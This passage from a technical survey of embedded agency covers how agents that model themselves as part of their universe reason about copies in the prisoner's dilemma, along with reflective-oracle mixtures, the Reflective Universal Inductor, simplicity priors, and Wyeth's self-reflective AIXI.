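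Meulemans and colleagues reply similarly. They accept that an agent outside the system it is modelling is correct to treat its action as an intervention. But an embedded agent's deliberation is one of the processes in its universe, and nothing outside that universe sets its action, so ignoring what the action reveals discards evidence. They argue that this makes predictions less accurate and leads to worse results, such as two copies defecting against each other. They also have a practical reason for their choice, since current AI models that predict sequences estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

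Their approach also avoids a difficulty in functional decision theory, where an agent must consider what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. For a deterministic program, a different output is logically impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of how to reason about such impossibilities. An embedded agent is uncertain which program it is running, so it can use ordinary conditional probabilities instead.

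The argument from accuracy does not settle the dispute, because two causal reasoners who both defect can also predict each other perfectly. The two sides disagree about the action a player doesn't take, and forecasts about that action can't be checked against an outcome. The argument from results is stronger in one respect, because copies that reason from evidence get 3 each while causal copies get 1 each. A causal decision theorist can answer that this shows which kind of program it is better to be, and that a player who already faces a cooperator would still get 5 by defecting.

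### What repeated play can test

As with Kalai and Lehrer's players, merging doesn't correct a player's beliefs about what would follow an action she avoids. Cooperation in these models depends on such a belief, player 1's belief that player 2 would defect if she did. She therefore expects about 1 from defecting, but would expect about 5 if she thought he would cooperate anyway.

For two real copies, it isn't clear what would make the belief true. She would be right if their shared program had chosen to defect, because both would have defected, but wrong if a fault had changed only her move, because he would still have cooperated. Neither event ever happens. An embedded equilibrium uses q to determine whether the belief is true, but q is an input to the definition and the players don't learn it from play.

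The same cooperation can arise between players who aren't copies. Suppose player 1 has the prior from the earlier example but with α = 0.6, and player 2 runs an unrelated program that always cooperates. She expects 2.4 from cooperating in the first round and 1.8 from defecting, so she cooperates. As he keeps cooperating, her probability that he is a copy rises to about 0.88. She then expects only about 1.5 from defecting, although it would give her 5. Her forecasts of actual play are accurate, and her prior contains a grain of truth because it includes the possibility of two players who always cooperate. If player 2 cooperates because he too believes, for his own reasons, that she would match him, they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium even though they aren't actually similar.

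Experience can also weaken a link. Suppose the player with the friendly and hostile universes cooperates in the first round and sees player 2 do the same. She is now almost certain that she lives in the friendly universe. Defecting in round two would lower her forecast of his cooperation only from about 0.90 to 0.82, so she would expect about 4.3 from defecting and 2.7 from cooperating. She stops cooperating because she has learned enough about him that her own action gives her little further evidence of what he will do. In the example with two copies, the link survives because every universe in which the copies are identical gives mismatched moves probability zero.

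The link is also fragile for a more general reason. In the true universe, players choose independently given the history, so player 2's chance of cooperating does not depend on player 1's current action. If player 1 keeps taking both actions with at least some fixed probability, her forecasts after each action must approach this chance. Then c and d converge, and cooperating is no longer her best response in the current round. Beliefs of this kind can support cooperation in the long run only if a player almost never defects.

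Random exploration, which helped Kim and Lee's agents correct their false beliefs, would thus undo cooperation between copies that care only about the current round. Suppose each copy defects by accident once in a thousand rounds, using its own random numbers. When one defects by accident, the other nearly always cooperates, and a player whose mixture contains a grain of truth eventually learns to expect cooperation even when she defects. She then prefers to defect, and so does her copy. If both copies used the same random numbers, they would defect by accident in the same rounds, and each accident would confirm that they act alike. Meulemans and colleagues leave exploration by embedded agents to future work and hope that it will help such agents escape false beliefs and reach embedded equilibria. The equilibrium they reach may depend on whether similar agents explore in the same way at the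 same time.

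## Priors that include the agent using them, from 2025

The convergence theorems for embedded agents assume that each agent's prior gives positive weight to the universe it lives in, which includes the agent. This was easy to arrange in the example with two copies, because the prior covered only a few simple kinds of strategy. It is much harder when the prior covers every universe a computer program can generate, because an agent that plans with such a prior is usually harder to compute than any of those universes.

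### One ordinary mixture for actions and observations

AIXI's prior covers environments, which take the agent's actions as given and predict only its observations. An obvious way to embed AIXI in its world is to have it predict its own actions as well. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses such an agent, called joint AIXI. Joint AIXI treats its actions and observations as one sequence and predicts them with Solomonoff's universal mixture, which covers every distribution whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. When it considers an action, it conditions the weights of its hypotheses on that action, so it treats its actions as evidence about the world.

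Joint AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses, because to compare actions it needs the mixture's forecasts, which are harder to compute than the hypotheses in the mixture. The merging theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that joint AIXI will learn to predict a sequence it helps produce. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the agent's actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

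In their example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each round, and its payoff is the number it chose. A person would see the pattern within a few rounds. But in 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that, for some sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before, the universal mixture never learns the rule. In infinitely many rounds, it gives the correct payoff a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, the probability of all the payoffs together, given the actions, would be below 0.00003 after 100 such rounds and would keep falling towards zero.

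AIXI's usual mixture does not have this problem. It gives the copying environment some weight w, so the probability it assigns to all the correct payoffs is at least w, whatever the actions are. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's.

The failure occurs because some of the programs behind the universal mixture stop printing, so its probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that in every deterministic environment, dividing both probabilities by their sum makes the forecasts of the correct payoff tend to 1. The original mixture must therefore give the wrong payoff a probability that shrinks to zero, but it fails to rule out that the sequence will end before the next payoff. Wyeth and Hutter think the same correction is unlikely to work for environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

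They also describe a mixture that avoids the failure without this correction. It turns each hypothesis into an environment before averaging, so an action no longer changes the weights directly. Actions still count as evidence under some hypotheses, and the mixture seems to give weight to both causal and evidential reasoning. It dominates AIXI's usual mixture, so it learns to predict the copying environment.

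These results don't prove that joint AIXI fails, because its choices may never produce the adversary's sequence, which no program can generate. An agent that chose 1 in every round of the copying environment, for example, would produce an endless run of ones, which the universal mixture learns to predict.

### Universes that can consult a reflective oracle

Meulemans and colleagues state the grain of truth problem for embedded agents as a search for a class of universes. The class must contain every computable universe and every universe that results from placing one or more embedded agents, whose priors cover the class itself, in a computable environment. It should otherwise contain as few incomputable universes as possible.

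The first solution extends the reflective-oracle class from strategies to universes. A universe is a program that reads the history so far and prints the next bit, and it can query the oracle about any program of the same kind. A fixed code translates the bits into actions and observations. As with strategies, the oracle completes programs that may never print their next bit, and the class contains a mixture that dominates all its members.

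An embedded agent that uses this mixture can use the oracle to estimate the mixture's forecasts and break ties, so the agent is also a program with access to the oracle. Joining its program to those of the environment and any other agents produces one program that prints everything that happens. This program is on the list of universes, so the agent's prior gives it positive weight.

Such a program can describe an agent whose prior includes the program itself, because the agent's code needs only a short rule for listing programs and weighting them by length, not a copy of every hypothesis. The list eventually includes the program that contains the rule, just as a short program that prints all the whole numbers eventually prints its own code, read as a number.

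The oracle also solves the problem of the copying environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Kusum proves this by comparing the mixture ρ with a hypothesis ν that borrows from it. In each round, ν draws the action with the probabilities that ρ forecasts and then sets the payoff equal to the action. Because programs with the oracle can use ρ's forecasts, ν belongs to the class and has some weight w. The forecasts of the actions cancel, so for every history h in which the payoffs match the actions

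ν(h) / ρ(h) = Π 1/ρ(eₖ | h₍ₖ₎aₖ) ≤ 1/w,

where eₖ is the payoff in round k. If w is 2^(−50), the mixture gives the correct payoff a probability of one half or less in at most 50 rounds. The same argument fails for the ordinary universal mixture, because no hypothesis in its class can draw actions with the mixture's own forecast probabilities.

Kusum's theorem also covers rules that involve chance, such as one where the payoff matches the action with probability 0.9, and rules that only limit a probability to a range. If describing the rule takes 50 bits, including a fixed overhead, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 17. This answers the question about chance for the reflective mixture, but the question remains open for the ordinary mixture.

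### The Reflective Universal Inductor

The second solution of Meulemans and colleagues is a predictor whose hypotheses can call the predictor itself. They call it the Reflective Universal Inductor. Each hypothesis is a program M that prints a sequence of bits, may toss coins and may query an oracle. Let w(M) be its prior weight and λ_M(h) the probability that it prints the history h. The predictor is the mixture

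ρ(h) = Σ w(M) · λ_M(h),

and its forecast that the bit b comes next is ρ(b | h) = ρ(hb)/ρ(h). A query to the oracle consists of a bit b, a history h and a threshold p. The oracle must answer 1 if ρ(b | h) is above p and 0 if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

The definition is circular, because ρ depends on what the programs print, which depends on the oracle's answers about ρ. Suppose there are only two programs. One has weight 0.3 and always prints 1. The other has weight 0.7, queries the oracle on whether the forecast for 1 is above one half, and prints 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. If x is the probability that the oracle answers yes, the forecast for 1 is 0.3 + 0.7(1 − x). If the oracle always answered yes, the forecast would be 0.3, and if it always answered no, the forecast would be 1, so either answer would be false. The oracle must therefore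 answer yes with probability 5/7, which makes the forecast exactly one half.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable oracle exists for every prior that gives each program some weight, as long as a program can approximate the weights from below. They do not know whether the resulting predictor is unique. The proof restricts the hypotheses to programs that, before printing each bit, set a maximum number of queries for that bit without consulting the oracle.

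The fixed-point argument for reflective oracles shows why such a limit helps. The argument works for a table of guesses for the new oracle's answers only if small changes in the table cause small changes in ρ.

Without a limit on queries, however, a small change in the table could cause a large change in ρ. Suppose a program repeats a query until the answer is 1 and then prints a bit. The program is certain to print the bit eventually if the chance of a 1 is one in a million, but it never prints the bit if the chance is zero. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the program prints the bit with a probability of about 0.001 in the first case, and this probability falls smoothly to zero as the chance of a 1 does. A reflective oracle needs no such limit, because it may treat a program that never stops as if it had printed a bit.

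### Comparing the two constructions

An agent can estimate the value of a finite plan to any precision with a number of queries it works out in advance, but exact values may require infinitely many queries, which the inductor's programs can't make. Meulemans and colleagues therefore let the agent plan approximately and improve over time. In round t, for example, it could plan t steps ahead with an error of at most 1/t. The universe containing such an agent belongs to the class, and several of these agents playing together approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in which each strategy is nearly optimal.

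| | Reflective-oracle universes | Reflective Universal Inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject of a query** | Any program that can use the oracle | The predictor's own forecast |
| **Programs that never print the next bit** | The oracle assigns their probability to 0 or 1 | Their probability is left out of the forecast |
| **Queries for each bit** | No limit | A limit set beforehand |
| **Planning** | Exact, over an infinite future | Approximate, over a finite but growing future |
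| **Agents' priors** | May differ | Must be the same |

Meulemans and colleagues consider the inductor closer in spirit to Solomonoff's original theory, because a reflective oracle can add probability to a forecast for reasons unrelated to how simple any hypothesis is. They acknowledge that this matters little in practice, since the reflective mixture still learns to predict the true universe, with the usual bound on its errors, if that universe never stops. They also find the inductor easier to compare with current AI systems, which use a trained predictor and do not make queries about arbitrary programs.

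Both constructions require all the agents to share an oracle, which is already hard to justify in a theory of how strangers come to predict each other. The inductor also requires them to share a prior. Kalai and Lehrer's players needed neither. Another advantage of reflective oracles is that some are limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the version of AIXI with such an oracle therefore has an algorithm whose output keeps improving the longer it runs, a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. The existence theorem for the inductor doesn't provide a comparable procedure.

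### Short descriptions and similar agents

Neither construction determines how strongly an agent should connect its own behaviour with that of others. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior creates this connection by itself. It weights each universe by roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the universe's shortest description. If two agents have unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each, describing both takes about 2,000 bits. If the programs have 600 bits in common, 1,400 are enough. Identical programs require only one copy and an instruction to run it twice.

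With a simplicity prior, the link in bits between a strategy π and an environment ν in the universe λ is roughly

K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ),

up to a constant. In the examples, where the environment is little more than the other agent, the link is about zero for unrelated programs, 600 bits for the programs that share 600 bits, and nearly 1,000 bits for the copies.

Meulemans and colleagues present this formula as an informal guide. Their theorem concerns the exact weights, which add up the contributions of all the programs that generate the same universe. They prove that for any number s, however large, at least one pair of a strategy and an environment has a link of more than s bits. This holds for every programming language, with any oracle or none. Under a simplicity prior, an agent and its environment are therefore never independent.

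The proof uses a family of universes that Meulemans and colleagues call contrived, in which the strategy and the environment both rely on the same hidden function. A more general theorem replaces this family with program templates that have gaps for subroutines. Suppose the strategy and the environment come from two such templates and share their subroutines, and each subroutine can be recovered from the finished program's behavior. Then some of these pairs also have arbitrarily large links. Neither theorem gives the size of the link for a typical pair. The average link under the prior must be positive, because it is zero only when the prior treats the strategy and the environment as independent, but the theorems don't give a minimum for it.

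A large link also doesn't mean an agent should expect to meet a copy of itself. Suppose that, given the agent's own 1,000-bit program, it takes 3 more bits to specify that the other player runs the same program, and n more bits to specify any other program of n bits. The relative weight of the copy is then 2^(−3), or 1/8. If the weights of all the other programs add up to 1, the probability of a copy is only 1/9, even though the link is nearly 1,000 bits. The link is large because it compares the copy with one unrelated 1,000-bit program, while the agent must also consider all the shorter programs.

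In the earlier example of two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, the players learned to cooperate if their prior probability of a copy was above 1/11. With 3 extra bits they would cooperate, but with 4 the probability would be 1/17 and they would defect forever. A difference of one bit can come from the choice of programming language, which the theory leaves open. The simplicity argument gives a good reason for linked beliefs but does not show that they are strong enough to change what an agent does.

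### Evidential planning one step ahead

Wyeth (2025) proposed a related agent, called self-reflective AIXI, in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* before Meulemans and colleagues published their work. The agent has a single reflective-oracle mixture over its actions and observations, and it takes the action with the highest expected payoff after updating on that action. Like Self-AIXI, it plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions.

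Wyeth wanted an agent that doesn't assume it will control everything it does later. Suppose a robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, because each time it would plan to behave properly once inside. Wyeth's agent would learn from its own past behaviour. If the reward is 1 for working properly in a room and 0 for misbehaving, and the agent has worked properly on a fifth of its visits, it values going in at about 0.2 and stays outside if it can get 0.4 there.

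Wyeth argues that such an agent eventually chooses nearly optimal actions, under assumptions that he admits are contrived. The environment and the interference must be programs that can use the oracle, and the interference must always leave every action a fixed chance of occurring. The agent explores through these accidental actions, as Kim and Lee's agents did through random ones.

Wyeth compares the agent's single prior with Self-AIXI's separate mixtures for strategies and environments, and the difference matters less than one might expect when all of them use the same reflective oracle. Each approach gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. A program can combine the forecasts of the two mixtures into one hypothesis about the whole history, which the single prior includes. Conversely, the single prior's forecasts of actions define a strategy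 and its forecasts of observations define an environment, so the separate mixtures include both. If each has weight 2^(−40) in its mixture, the two mixtures together give any history at least 2^(−80) of the probability that the single prior gives it.

This is compatible with the very large links in some universes, because when an agent with linked beliefs treats its action as evidence of something, an agent with separate beliefs can treat the action as its cause. In the example, the agent with separate beliefs loses at most 80 bits of predictive accuracy over the whole history by doing this, but the two agents may act differently early on, or disagree for much longer about actions they never take. Wyeth concludes that the choice between the two priors is only a choice of starting bias. The comparison does not apply to Kalai and Lehrer's known repeated games, where independent beliefs rule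 out any effect of a player's action on the others' moves in the same round.

### Trusting one's future self

Like Self-AIXI, Wyeth's agent can miss a good opportunity because it doubts its own later choices. In his example, an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island but may never jump in, because it isn't sure it would then choose to swim rather than sink.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for any fixed k, an agent that plans k steps ahead can fall into this kind of trap even if it has a simplicity prior that contains a grain of truth. In their environment, one action gives a reward of R each round, while the other gives nothing for the first k rounds in a row and 1 in every round after that. With γ = 0.9 and k = 10, waiting for the higher reward is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the agent should wait if R is 0.33. But its ten-step plan covers only the unrewarded rounds, and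 its self-model predicts that it will then return to the first action. For a suitable choice of programming language, the agent takes the first action forever. This disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that their off-policy condition holds for all reasonable classes.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent's strategy is nearly optimal if the agent is nearly certain of the true environment and of its own way of choosing. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it never takes. If the swimmer's strategy is to stay on the island, jumping in would be evidence that it follows a different strategy, just as investing was for Self-AIXI. Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles might repair the proof, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

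An agent that planned all its later actions would jump in and swim, but it would also keep sending the robot into the radiation. Wyeth thinks some such trade-off may be unavoidable. One could raise the prior weight of the hypothesis that the agent will choose well, but he finds this clumsy and would prefer to give the agent such knowledge as logical statements.

He also leaves open what happens if the agent reads its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its next action, and would then have to evaluate alternatives it considers nearly impossible. Their values stay well defined because the mixture retains a little uncertainty. But the less probable an alternative becomes, the more the agent's estimate of its value depends on unlikely hypotheses about what kind of agent would choose it.

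Wyeth has not studied how the agent plays against copies of itself, though he expects that it would need a cooperative oracle. The theory also doesn't cover limited computing power. An agent with a reflective oracle has no use for a calculator or notes on paper, but any agent that is really part of a computable universe must use its computing power sparingly. Wyeth accepts that a theory of embedded agents without such limits may describe nothing that could exist, but he pursues it because some problems of embedded agents, such as interference with their actions, don't seem to depend on how much they can compute.
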